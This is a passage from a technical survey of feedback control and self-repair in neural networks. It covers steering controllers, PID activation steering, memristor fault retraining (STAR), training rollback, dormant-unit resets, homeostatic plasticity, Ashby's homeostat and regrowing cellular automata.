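Calculating the corrections takes much more computation than applying a range limit, because a correction in an early layer changes the distances in all later layers. The solver starts with the simple choice u = E(x) − x and runs the network forward. It then works backwards through the layers, calculating how each state affects the later costs and adjusting each correction ten times. It does all this three times, while an ordinary network needs only a single forward pass. The backward passes are useful because they carry information from later layers to earlier ones.

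Chen, Li and Zhang tested the controller on images that an attacker had altered slightly to cause mistakes. The table shows accuracy with and without control when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 3%, or 1.6% for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Network | Image set | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.7% → 92.8% | 0% → 63.9% |
| ResNet-18, trained to resist attacks | CIFAR-10 | 82.4% → 87.5% | 48.7% → 66.6% |
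| Wide ResNet-28-10, trained to resist attacks | CIFAR-100 | 57.0% → 56.8% | 25.0% → 30.8% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | Tiny-ImageNet | 57.7% → 59.9% | 0.2% → 46.1% |

The attacker in these tests knew everything about the network but nothing about the controller. That is a serious limitation, because earlier defences that relied on the structure of the data have failed against attacks designed to defeat them. The disturbances also entered through the image, so these results don't show how well the controller would correct a fault that begins inside the network.

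The set point matters here too. With a less suitable autoencoder, the controlled ResNet-18 correctly classified only 83.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 40.3% of attacked ones. Even with the better autoencoder, it did slightly worse on clean images than with no controller. The controller reads the live state and acts before the network produces its output, but the network doesn't need it to function normally.

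Later designs have applied control theory to language models and robots, usually with simpler controllers that don't need a solver.

### Proportional, integral and derivative control

The most common of these simpler designs is the PID controller, which engineers have used in machinery for about a century. It adds up three terms. The proportional term depends on the current error, the integral term on the sum of all errors so far, and the derivative term on how fast the error is changing.

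Suppose a cart starts at rest, 10 metres short of its target, with a steady headwind. At each step it keeps half of its speed, gains speed equal to the controller's push, and loses 1 to the wind. It then moves forward by its new speed. The controller uses this formula:

push = 0.5 × error + 0.1 × sum of errors + 0.5 × change in error

The table shows how far short of the target the cart is when the controller uses only the first term, the first two, or all three. Negative numbers mean the cart has gone past the target. The change in error counts as zero at the start, since there is no earlier error to compare it with.

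| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Proportional and integral | 10 | 5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | −3.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| All three | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |

With only the proportional term, the cart ends up 2 metres short. At that distance the push is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which balances the wind, so the cart gets no closer. Engineers call this remaining gap a steady-state error.

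The integral term removes the shortfall, because the sum of past errors keeps growing as long as the cart is short of the target. By the time the cart arrives, that sum is large enough to push it about 3.5 metres too far. The derivative term is negative while the error is shrinking quickly, which reduces the push and cuts the overshoot to 1.1 metres.

### PID Steering

In October 2025, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), applied these terms to steering vectors. They treat the layers of a language model as steps in time. The error at a layer, r(k), is the average activation on prompts with the desired behaviour minus the average on prompts without it. The steering vector for the layer is:

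u(k) = Kp × r(k) + Ki × (r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + Kd × (r(k) − r(k−1))

The gains Kp, Ki and Kd set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. Nguyen and colleagues show that several existing steering methods amount to using only the proportional term, which would explain why some of the error remains in later layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the error settled above zero with that term alone. Adding the integral term removed the remaining error but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced.

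They tested PID Steering on reducing toxic language, where lower scores are better:

| Model | No steering | Best earlier method tested | PID Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Llama3-8B | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |

The advantage over the earlier method is modest compared with the variation between runs, which was about 0.2 percentage points for Gemma and 0.4 to 0.5 for Llama. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama.

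PID Steering computes every vector from training-set averages before the model sees a new prompt, so it does not measure the error in the live run. The sequential version uses feedback during this preparation. It applies the correction at one layer to the training prompts, then measures the error that remains at the next layer. Once computed, the vectors stay the same for every prompt.

A fixed vector can correct the average error but still be too strong for one prompt and too weak for another, so Finlayson and colleagues adjusted the strength at each token when they steered between basins.

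The framework also covers directional ablation, which removes the current activation's component along a chosen direction. This version responds to the current activation, but so does ordinary directional ablation without a PID controller. The integral and derivative terms still come from earlier data. In the grades above, PID Steering doesn't qualify even as an external report, because it has no diagnostic while the model is answering.

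### Controlling neurons in a robot model

The design in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, June 2026) does measure its error during the run. The team used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They selected ten neurons whose outputs favour words about motion, such as "up" and "forward". An earlier method made the arm move higher or faster by holding such neurons at a constant value.

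Babu and colleagues let a PID controller choose the clamped value at each time step. To make the arm faster, they set a target speed of 30 centimetres per second and used the difference between the target and current speeds as the error. They kept the value between 0 and 20 because stronger interventions made the robot worse at its tasks.

They also trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it both for steering the arm and for completing the task. It reads the ten neurons' activations and can set each one separately. The table shows the speed results for two sets of simulated tasks. The LIBERO figures are averages over its four task groups.

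| Control of the neurons | LIBERO: tasks completed | LIBERO: speed (cm/s) | BridgeData V2: tasks completed | BridgeData V2: speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 14.2 | 40.0% | 16.9 |
| Constant value of 20 | 1.9% | 12.3 | 14.9% | 25.2 |
| PID | 72.5% | 14.3 | 45.8% | 18.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 76.1% | 14.2 | 48.9% | 21.4 |

On LIBERO, both controllers avoided the collapse that the strong constant clamp caused, but they hardly changed the arm's average speed, which stayed at less than half the target. A weak constant clamp, set to 5, also did little harm, and the arm completed 71.6% of the tasks. The results on BridgeData V2 are better evidence for feedback. There the constant clamp made the arm move fastest but caused most attempts to fail, while both controllers increased the speed and completed more tasks than the unsteered model.

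One LIBERO task, putting a mug in a microwave, shows why adjusting the clamp can help. A constant upward push made the arm hit the top of the microwave. The learned controller reduced the push while the mug was going in.

Feedback may not fully explain the learned controller's success. Babu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each task and rewarded it for completing that task, so it also had practice that the unsteered model lacked. Replaying the controller's settings from one attempt during another would show how much it gains from reading the current activations.

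The PID version is a real control loop, but it measures the arm rather than the model's internal state. It can correct slow movement without detecting its cause inside the network. The robot doesn't depend on either controller for its ordinary work, since it completes most LIBERO tasks without steering.

### Delay and gain

A loop can make things worse even when its sensor is accurate and its set point is right. The gain is how strongly the loop responds to an error. With no delay, a simple loop changes the error like this:

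next error = current error − gain × current error

A gain of 0.5 halves the error at each step, and a gain of 1 removes it in one step. With a gain between 1 and 2, the loop overshoots by less each time, but above 2 the overshoots grow.

Now suppose the reading arrives one step late, so the loop corrects for the previous error instead of the current one. In each row of the table, the error is 8 both at the start and one step earlier.

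| Gain | Delay | Step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | One step | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | One step | 8 | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | One step | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.5 | One step | 8 | −4 | −16 | −10 | 14 | 29 | 8 |

A gain of 1 removes the error in one step when there is no delay, but with a delay it makes the error swing between 8 and −8 forever. The error reaches zero at step 1, but the loop is still responding to the old reading of 8, so it pushes the error to −8. With the same delay, a gain of 1.5 makes the swings grow.

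Longer delays require weaker corrections. The error dies away only if the gain is below 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, 0.62 with two steps and 0.15 with ten.

Activation capping avoids delay within a layer because it measures and corrects the same activation before the next layer uses it. The robot's PID controller has some delay, since the speed changes only after the arm has moved. A language model that corrects its own text has a longer delay because it has to generate the mistake before it can read it.

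Amplification inside the network also limits the gain. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their loop with proportional and integral terms is stable if

q + M × Ki < 1

M is the most any layer can amplify an error, and q is the most any layer can amplify one after the proportional correction. If M is 1.2 and q is 0.6, the condition guarantees stability for any integral gain below 0.33. In the experiments, steering became unreliable when the integral gain was high and the proportional gain was low, and adding a small derivative term usually fixed this.

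An engineer who adds a controller to a network has to account for the correction the network already performs. If later layers remove 60% of a disturbance and the new controller subtracts another 60% of the original amount, the total correction is 120% and the state overshoots.

### Building a network that needs its loop

Normalisation, a standard part of a transformer, does meet all three conditions. It measures the length of the current residual stream and immediately rescales the stream. An ordinary transformer would fail if this step were deleted without other changes. Normalisation never checks its result, but no check is necessary because dividing the stream by its measured length always gives the intended length.

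Normalisation wouldn't repair most faults. If a disturbance turns the residual stream in the wrong direction, normalisation corrects the vector's length but leaves its direction wrong. An essential loop can therefore regulate a quantity that is a poor indicator of whether the network is working properly. To repair a function, a loop has to measure something that changes when that function fails.

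Ranger, activation capping and the controllers for images and robots are meant to measure something closer to function, but their designers added them to networks that already worked. Unsurprisingly, those networks still work without them. Engineers could instead train a network with its controller running from the start, then hold the correction at its average value on clean inputs. A sharp drop in performance would show that the network had learned to depend on the live reading.

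## Repair by changing a network's weights

Most of the controllers described so far adjust activations without changing the weights. This can work only if the information the network needs still reaches the point of correction. Suppose a network has three inputs, and the third always equals the sum of the other two. Two hidden units copy the first two inputs, so a = x₁ and b = x₂, and the output is a + b. A fault then leaves the weight from x₁ to a stuck at zero.

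When the inputs are 3, 1 and 4, the output falls from 4 to 1. Later layers receive a = 0 and b = 1, and they would receive the same values if x₁ were 30, so nothing that reads only a and b can restore the right answer. New weights can restore it because x₃ still carries the missing information.

| Network | a | b | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Damaged | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
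| Retrained so that a = x₃ − x₂ | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Retrained so that b = x₃ | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

Computing a from x₃ − x₂ restores the old internal states, while copying x₃ into b is a new solution that gives the same output. The difference doesn't matter if only a + b is used, but a second output that reads a − b would work after the first repair and fail after the second. Range limits and steering vectors calibrated on the old activations could also fail after the second repair. After severe damage, however, it may be impossible to restore the old states, so the network would need a new solution.

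### Retraining towards recorded activations

A memristor is an electronic device whose conductance can store a number. A grid of memristors, called a crossbar, stores a layer's weights and multiplies inputs by them in the same place. Conductance can't be negative, so each weight is stored as the difference between two conductances. As memristors age, some get permanently stuck at one conductance.

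In *STAR*, Khan, Han and Sengupta (2026) simulated this kind of damage. Each fault was equally likely to leave a conductance stuck at zero or at twice the layer's normal maximum. Retraining can change only the conductances that aren't stuck.

The networks learn by equilibrium propagation, a method suited to such hardware. The neurons update repeatedly until their activities settle. They then settle twice more, once with the outputs nudged slightly towards the right answer and once with the outputs nudged away from it. The change in the weight between two neurons is proportional to

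(product of their activities when nudged towards) − (product when nudged away)

If the activities are 0.6 and 0.5 in one case and 0.5 and 0.4 in the other, the difference between their products is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, so the weight rises. Each weight change depends only on the two neurons that the weight connects.

STAR adds a second nudge. Before any fault occurs, the researchers record each neuron's average activity for each class of image. During retraining on an image of class y, they penalise departures from that record:

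R = (1/N) × sum over hidden layers of ½ × (distance from the recorded activities for class y)²

N is the number of hidden layers. The total penalty during the nudged phases is

β × task error + βᵣ × R + βₒ × (the same kind of penalty for the output layer)

where the three constants set the strength of each nudge. If a neuron's recorded average for cats is 0.8 and its current activity is 0.5, it adds ½ × 0.3² = 0.045 to its layer's term, and the nudge raises its activity. The method never needs to find the faulty weights.

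The table compares STAR with plain retraining, which uses the same procedure without the added penalties. It gives the lowest and highest fault rates for each network. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and the CIFAR sets contain small photographs in 10 or 100 classes.

| Network and images | Accuracy before faults | Fault rate | Plain retraining | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 97.95% | 50% | 68.49% | 94.10% |
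| | | 90% | 25.68% | 73.21% |
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | 97.42% | 50% | 42.65% | 82.99% |
| | | 90% | 15.55% | 49.31% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.42% | 9% | 33.07% | 75.86% |
| | | 13% | 21.89% | 69.97% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 66.38% | 8% | 44.05% | 63.30% |
| | | 12% | 8.29% | 52.43% |

The convolutional networks tolerate far fewer faults because they reuse each weight at every position in the image. The largest gain, 59 percentage points, came on CIFAR-10 with 12% of the conductances faulty.

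Plain retraining was also much less predictable than STAR. On CIFAR-100 with a fault rate of 10%, its accuracy averaged 12.88% with a standard deviation of 16.48 points over five random fault patterns, because some networks recovered and others collapsed. STAR averaged 59.73% with a standard deviation of 2.06 points.

Some of this advantage comes from the short retraining schedule of 20 passes through the images on CIFAR-100 and a single pass on MNIST. When Khan and colleagues extended the CIFAR-100 schedule to 50 passes, plain retraining rose to 37.76% and STAR to 63.69%, which shrank the gap from 47 points to 26. Part of STAR's benefit is therefore that it reaches sooner a recovery that plain retraining sometimes reaches later. The researchers also tuned the strength of the repair nudge for each network.

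### Whether the old states are what helps

STAR is meant to restore the old internal states, but the evidence that it succeeds is indirect, because Khan and colleagues report accuracy, not how closely the repaired activations match the recorded ones. The record also holds only one average per class, so it doesn't capture how the healthy network distinguished one cat from another.

STAR worked nearly as well with even coarser records. In a version of the CIFAR-100 network with 4-bit weights, it reached 50.70% accuracy with full-precision records and 51.24% with 2-bit records. With 1-bit records, which keep only whether a neuron is active for a class, it reached 47.21%, compared with 7.04% for plain retraining. The smaller records matter for hardware because the full-precision record takes up 23.14 MB, almost six times as much as the weights, while the 2-bit record takes up 1.45 MB.

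It also suggests that the record might help a damaged network learn by giving every hidden layer a separate target for each class, even if those targets had nothing to do with the network's past. Researchers could test this by retraining with records from a different healthy network, or with each layer's targets shuffled among its neurons. If those worked equally well, STAR would be using the extra guidance to find new solutions rather than restoring old ones.

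With 50% or 70% of its conductances faulty, the one-layer MNIST network did about equally well over a wide range of repair strengths. With 90% faulty, a weak nudge towards the old activities worked best and stronger ones reduced accuracy. The surviving weights probably could not reproduce those activities, so a strong nudge interfered with learning the task.

### A record made after an unnoticed fault

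STAR cannot check whether its record came from a healthy network. In the experiments, the researchers recorded the activities of a network they knew to be healthy and did not test a record made after a fault. Such a record would make the damaged state the set point. In the three-input network, it would list a = 0 as normal, and the penalty would discourage the repair that returns a to 3.

The harm depends on how strongly the task pulls activity away from the recorded value. Suppose the task favours an activity of 0.8 in a neuron, a late record lists it as 0.3, and each pull is proportional to the neuron's distance from that target. If the pulls are equally strong, the neuron settles at 0.55. If the pull towards the record is four times as strong, it settles at 0.4. A late record does less harm if it was made after the network had adapted to the fault, because it then describes a working network,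 although not the original one.

Making the record before the device goes into service and never replacing it is a precaution that suits networks that no longer learn. If a network keeps learning, repair from that record would pull it back towards an outdated state. For such a network, an engineer could store a test score with each record, refuse to save a new record when the score had dropped, and keep several dated records in case the newest one was bad.

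STAR is an externally triggered fix under the three-question test for a control loop. It uses the current activities to change the weights during retraining, but it doesn't detect faults, so something else has to start the retraining and supply labelled images. STAR also didn't improve accuracy in a healthy network, which reached 66.18% with it and 66.50% without it after the same retraining schedule.

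### Learning from current feedback

Zhou and Basu (2025) avoided the risk of a bad record by designing a decoder that works without one. The decoder is for brain implants and turns brain activity into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. A decoder with fixed weights may gradually get worse because neural activity drifts over time and electrodes shift or break. Stopping the device to retrain it would take away some of the user's independence.

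Their decoder keeps its first two layers fixed and adjusts the last one during use, with a method called Banditron. After each prediction, it receives feedback only on whether the prediction was right. It usually gives its best answer but sometimes tries one at random. If the random answer is right, the decoder strengthens the connections from the currently active units to that answer and weakens those to the answer it would otherwise have given.

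In tests on recorded data, accuracy remained stable over long periods. In simulated use with disturbances, the method performed about as well as one that updates every layer, with 99% fewer multiplications during training. It is not designed to restore the original activations, and it could not compensate for damage that removed the relevant signal from the first two layers.

This design comes closer to an essential loop than STAR does. It uses the results of its current predictions to keep adjusting the weights, and its ordinary work depends on those adjustments because drift is normal in an implant. The feedback still has to come from outside the network, and false error reports would train the decoder to make errors.

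### Rolling back harmful updates

A single bad batch of examples or a numerical error during training can produce an update that ruins weights built up over many earlier steps. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, January 2026) describes a controller that checks each update before accepting it.

The controller measures the network's average loss on 16 fixed examples that the training procedure doesn't learn from. (Loss is a measure of error, so lower is better.) It compares this probe loss with a running average from previously accepted updates:

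v = probe loss after the proposed update − running average

If v is no greater than a tolerance ε, the controller accepts the update, saves the new state and updates the running average:

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × new probe loss

If v is greater than ε, the controller restores the last accepted state and leaves the average unchanged. Suppose the average is 1.00, ε is 0.5 and α is 0.1. If an update gives a probe loss of 1.20, the controller accepts it and the average rises to 1.02. If the next update gives a loss of 6.00, v is 4.98 and the controller rejects it.

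The rollback restores the optimiser's memory as well as the weights. Many optimisers keep running averages of past gradients (the directions in which the loss changes fastest) and use them to choose later steps. If the controller restored only the weights, the rejected update could still distort training through those averages.

To test the controller, Or trained a ResNet-18 image classifier and a small transformer that predicts the next character of a synthetic text. Each run lasted 250 updates, and Or multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten updates, starting at update 120. Protected and unprotected runs started from the same weights and used the same batches, and Or repeated the comparison with 20 random seeds.

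In the unprotected image classifiers, the probe loss rose sharply and then fell slowly, at a rate that varied greatly between runs. Their weights also grew larger and stayed larger until the end. With the controller, the loss peaked lower and returned to normal sooner, and the weights stayed close to their usual size. The transformer results were similar. Rollbacks rarely happened outside the period of amplified gradients. By contrast, a version of the controller that monitored the loss on the training batches reacted later and raised many false alarms.

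The injected failure was easy to detect, and Or calls it intentionally severe. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that limits the length of the gradient, directly addresses this kind of failure. Or correctly argues that clipping can't undo a bad update that has already happened, but did not test it against rollback. The experiment therefore shows that rollback works, but doesn't establish that it was the best protection against this failure.

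Gradual damage can get past the controller. When the probe loss rises by a steady amount at each update, the running average rises too, and v levels off at that amount divided by α. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the controller would accept a rise of 0.05 per update indefinitely, which adds up to 5 after 100 updates. This is consistent with Or's guarantee, which limits how far one accepted update can exceed the recent average but allows a larger total rise with every update. The saved state is always the last accepted one, so it deteriorates along with the network. An older snapshot and a fixed upper limit on the probe loss would catch this case.

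With only 16 examples, the probe can also miss some harm. An update that ruined the classifier's ability to recognise trucks might pass if the probe contained no trucks. A larger probe would reduce that risk but take longer. With 16 probe examples and training batches of 128, the check adds roughly 4% to the computation for an update, assuming a full training step takes three times as much computation per example as a prediction.

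The controller reads the current state and acts before the damage becomes part of the network. It is a triggered fix because it intervenes only when something goes wrong, and unlike STAR, it detects the fault itself. The network being trained plays no part in the decision. The repair returns the network to an earlier state, so it can't produce a solution that the network hasn't already had.

### Units that stop contributing

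Some damage builds up over thousands of updates that each seem harmless. One common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If training pushes the total below zero for every input, the unit always outputs zero. The gradient for its incoming weights is then also zero, so ordinary training can't easily make the unit active again.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in networks that learn to play Atari games. They gave each unit a score:

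score = unit's average activity / average activity of all units in its layer

Activity here means the size of a unit's output, ignoring its sign. Suppose four units have average activities of 2, 1, 0.98 and 0.02. The layer's average is 1, so each unit's score equals its average activity. With a threshold of 0.025, only the last unit counts as dormant. Unlike the dormant backups that interpretability researchers look for, such a unit does not take over when another component fails. Deleting the dormant units during training did not harm performance.

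The number of dormant units grew during training, particularly when the network made more updates for each step of play. Changing targets seem to be an important cause. In an image classifier with fixed labels, dormancy declined during training, but it increased when the researchers kept shuffling the labels. Reinforcement learning resembles the second case because the network's targets change as it gets better at the game.

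Their remedy, ReDo, checks each unit's score at regular intervals. It gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights, which make it active again, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that this activity doesn't disturb the output. Training can then increase the outgoing weights if the unit's new signal is useful. ReDo kept the number of dormant units low and improved the agents' performance, most clearly in the runs with many updates per step of play.

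### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Dormancy is one symptom of a broader problem called loss of plasticity, in which a network trained for a long time on changing tasks becomes worse at learning new ones. This differs from forgetting, in which a network becomes worse at old tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated loss of plasticity in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. In one test, a network had to learn a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. In a 2023 version of the work, accuracy was 89% on an early task but 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers would achieve.

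Their method, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a small number of units throughout training. For each unit, it maintains a running measure of usefulness:

new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × size of activity × sum of the sizes of the outgoing weights

A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if later units hardly use its output. The method replaces the lowest-scoring units with new ones that have random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, as ReDo does. New units start with a low score because their outgoing weights are zero, so the method does not replace them for a set number of updates.

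Replacement is slow. In one network, the last hidden layer had 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001 per unit per update, or about one unit every 200 updates. Networks trained this way kept learning new tasks without the long decline.

In ReDo, the score determines both which units to reset and how many, so a healthy layer needs no resets. This makes ReDo a triggered fix. The score in continual backpropagation is also computed from the network's current state, but it determines only which units to replace. Replacement continues constantly at a rate fixed in advance. Because the method doesn't measure whether the network is losing its ability to learn, it can't respond when the loss speeds up.

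A network that learns one fixed task and then stops can function normally without either method, but one that has to learn for years may need regular replacement to keep working.

Later work weakens the case for treating dormant units as the main fault. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle and colleagues, 2024) concluded that several mechanisms can each cause plasticity loss, so preventing one isn't enough. Combining layer normalisation with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, worked well in many of their tests. That combination doesn't require diagnosing individual units, so good results from resets don't prove that finding the faulty units is essential.

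Resetting individual weights may also work better than resetting whole units. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2025) compared ReDo and continual backpropagation, which reset whole units, with a method that resets the least useful weights. Resetting weights preserved plasticity better in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation. In large enough networks without normalisation, the approaches did equally well. The result for small networks makes sense because resetting a unit discards all of its incoming weights, including any good ones. The result for normalised networks matters more in practice because transformers use normalisation throughout.

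### Keeping neurons within a working range

Animal brains also have to prevent neurons from falling silent or firing too much. One way is homeostatic plasticity, which strengthens a neuron's connections when it has been too quiet and weakens them when it has been too active. Suppose a neuron has four incoming connections with strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and together they make it fire ten times a second. If the strongest connection fails, the rate falls to six. Multiplying the other three by 10/6 gives strengths of about 1.67, 3.33 and 5, which restores the rate to ten.

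The scaling preserves the relative strengths of the surviving connections, so the neuron keeps what it had learned about those inputs. But it still lacks the signal from the lost connection, so it may fire at the wrong times even though its firing rate is back to normal.

In a November 2026 interview in Коммерсантъ, *Как живой* ("Lifelike"), Alexey Zharinov of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology described an artificial network with this kind of regulation. It is a spiking network, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses, as biological neurons do. Its neurons tend to fire in bursts separated by silence. Zharinov said the network goes quiet if bursts become too rare and can no longer process information if they become too frequent or too long.

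Накануне.RU's news summary *Ученых МФТИ и ННГУ научили мозг саморегулироваться* (2026) describes a network in which each neuron has a target firing rate. The network strengthens the signal to a neuron that has been silent for too long and weakens the signal to one that fires too often. It also has a faster mechanism, short-term depression, which temporarily weakens heavily used connections. This can stop a sudden burst of activity before the slower regulation responds.

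Khan and colleagues simulated a related loop while developing STAR. The loop had ten spiking neurons and one astrocyte, a type of brain cell that can influence the connections between neurons. Halfway through the 400-second simulation, they permanently fixed some connections at zero or at their maximum. The astrocyte's signals strengthened the remaining connections after the zero faults and weakened them after the maximum faults. In both cases the average firing rate moved back towards its earlier level without a stored record of the healthy network. But the input was random noise, so the network had no task on which it could lose or regain performance.

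Homeostatic rules can also work in ordinary deep networks. In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Meisel (2026) adjusted each connection using only the activity of the neuron that receives its signal. At the start, activity faded from layer to layer in some networks and grew in others. The rule moved both kinds towards the boundary between fading and growth, although it did not measure the network as a whole.

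At that boundary, a small disturbance on average neither grows nor shrinks as it passes through the layers. This lets signals survive in a deep network, but the rule therefore doesn't make the network erase disturbances. When Meisel combined the rule with ordinary training, the rule counteracted a drift towards growing activity but competed with learning the task, because some weight changes that would have reduced the network's errors also moved it away from the set point.

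Homeostatic plasticity can regulate the number of connections as well as their strength. *Spatiotemporal bursting in simulated cultures of cortical neurons* (2026) describes simulations in which initially unconnected neurons extend or withdraw their branches until they reach a stable firing rate. This is a simple form of growth by local rules, which can also rebuild larger structures after damage.

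Homeostatic plasticity responds continuously to a network's live activity, and Zharinov's account implies that a bursting network would stop working without it, so it is a good candidate for an essential loop. A stricter test would let such a network settle, then hold its regulated connections at their average strengths while the input changed. The test would have to measure performance on the task, because a network can have normal firing rates and still give wrong answers.

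## Recovery in self-organising systems and robots

Homeostatic plasticity changes a neuron's connections in the direction that brings its firing rate back to the target. A machine can also recover without information about which direction helps. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that changed its own wiring at random and kept the first arrangement that worked.

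### Ashby's homeostat

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) used the term essential variables for the quantities that an animal must keep within limits to survive, such as its temperature. In the homeostat, the essential variables are the angles of four pivoted magnets, which must stay within about 45° of the centre. Each magnet sits on a unit that sends out a current proportional to the magnet's angle. The currents from all four units pull on every magnet, and two settings on each connection fix the direction and strength of the pull. Depending on these settings, the units either return a displaced magnet to the centre or drive each other further and further out.

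A rotary switch in each unit can replace some of these settings with values that Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The four switches have 25 positions each, which gives 390,625 combinations. A switch moves only while its magnet is beyond the limit.

Ashby recorded one disturbance in a single unit whose output fed back into itself:

1. The operator reverses the connection, so the current that used to pull the magnet towards the centre now pushes it away.
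2. The magnet swings outwards with growing speed and passes the limit.
3. The switch moves to a new random setting, which also drives the magnet outwards. Two more settings fail in the same way.
4. The fourth setting happens to pull the magnet inwards. The magnet returns to the centre and the switch stops.
5. The operator pushes the magnet aside as a test, and it comes back.

The machine has no way to identify what the operator changed. The switch must also pause for two or three seconds at each position, because a good setting could otherwise be discarded before it had time to bring the magnet back inside the limit.

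Ashby called a system ultrastable if it has an inner loop that corrects small displacements and an outer loop that replaces the inner loop's settings when they fail. An ordinary autopilot with its controls connected backwards would keep increasing the aircraft's roll. An ultrastable one would also increase the roll, but only until the roll reached a limit and the settings began to change.

In another test, the operator joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the machine unstable, and it searched until it found settings that worked with the fibre in place. When the operator removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because its new settings were suited to the joined magnets.

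### Why the search slows down

If every part of a machine affects every other, a new setting for one part can upset the rest, so all the parts must have the right settings at the same time. Suppose each part has a 50% chance of becoming stable in any given second. The table shows the average wait if all the parts must become stable in the same second, if they can do so one after another, and if each can search separately and keep a stable setting once it finds one.

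| Parts | All in the same second | One after another | Separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 seconds | 8 seconds | about 4 seconds |
| 20 | 12 days | 40 seconds | about 6 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries | 33 minutes | about 11 seconds |

The example with 1,000 parts is Ashby's. His book gives eight minutes for the middle case, but its formula gives 33 minutes. The homeostat works because it has only four units, and Ashby accepted that a brain could not adapt this way if all its cells were fully connected.

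Completely separate parts would adapt quickly but could not coordinate, so Ashby proposed systems whose parts interact only at some times. One part could then keep its settings while another searches. This would also address a second weakness of the homeostat, which usually loses its solution to one situation when it adapts to another and is no quicker to find it again.

### Patterns that grow back

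A neural cellular automaton avoids searching after damage, because training has already found a rule that rebuilds the pattern. Each cell in the grid holds a short list of numbers and uses the shared network to update it:

new state = old state + network(states of the cell and its neighbours)

Some of the numbers are the cell's visible colour, and the rest are hidden values that cells can use to pass information along.

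A hand-written rule for a row of six cells shows how regrowth can work without any cell detecting damage. The first cell stays at 0. Each of the other five cells takes the smaller of its neighbours' values and adds 1.

| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Before damage | 0 1 2 3 4 5 |
| Three cells set to zero | 0 1 0 0 0 5 |
| 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 2 2 2 2 |
| 3 | 0 1 2 3 3 3 |
| 4 | 0 1 2 3 4 4 |
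| 5 | 0 1 2 3 4 5 |

At first the damage spreads to the last cell, which had been intact. The correct values then advance from the left by one cell per step. The pattern returns only because the first cell follows a different rule from the others. If it followed the same rule, the numbers would keep climbing.

Such a rule is hard to write by hand for a detailed picture, so researchers train the network instead. In the procedure that Spitznagel and Keuper review, the grid starts from a seed and runs for a random number of steps. The program compares the visible colours with the target picture, then traces the error back through all the steps to adjust the network. Only a random selection of cells updates at each step, so the rule has to work without cells changing in unison. The program also stores finished grids in a pool and starts later training runs from them, sometimes after cutting a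 hole in the grid or changing the target. This trains the network to keep a picture stable and to repair it.

The main test used five emoji. In one condition, the researchers zeroed a circular patch. In the other, they left the picture unchanged but changed the code that sets which emoji every cell draws. The last column gives the visible error just before they zeroed the patch and 300 steps later (lower is better).

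| What each cell receives from its surroundings | Recovery from a hole | Recovery after a new target | Error before and after the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed edge filters | 84.92% | 93.64% | 0.124, 0.144 |
| 3×3 block | 58.74% | 95.75% | 0.060, 0.128 |
| 3×3 block, with attention | 85.78% | 95.05% | 0.010, 0.026 |
| 5×5 block | 89.58% | 98.34% | 0.025, 0.042 |
| 3×3 sampling points that can shift | 96.17% | 98.33% | 0.035, 0.041 |
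| 3×3 block plus a wider, sparser one | 98.32% | 99.64% | 0.001, 0.005 |

The recovery percentages can mislead. Edge filters score much higher than the plain 3×3 block but end with a worse picture, because their picture was already poor before the damage. The new-target test changes the goal, like turning the dial on a thermostat, while the hole removes cells. Every design handled the new target better than the loss of cells.

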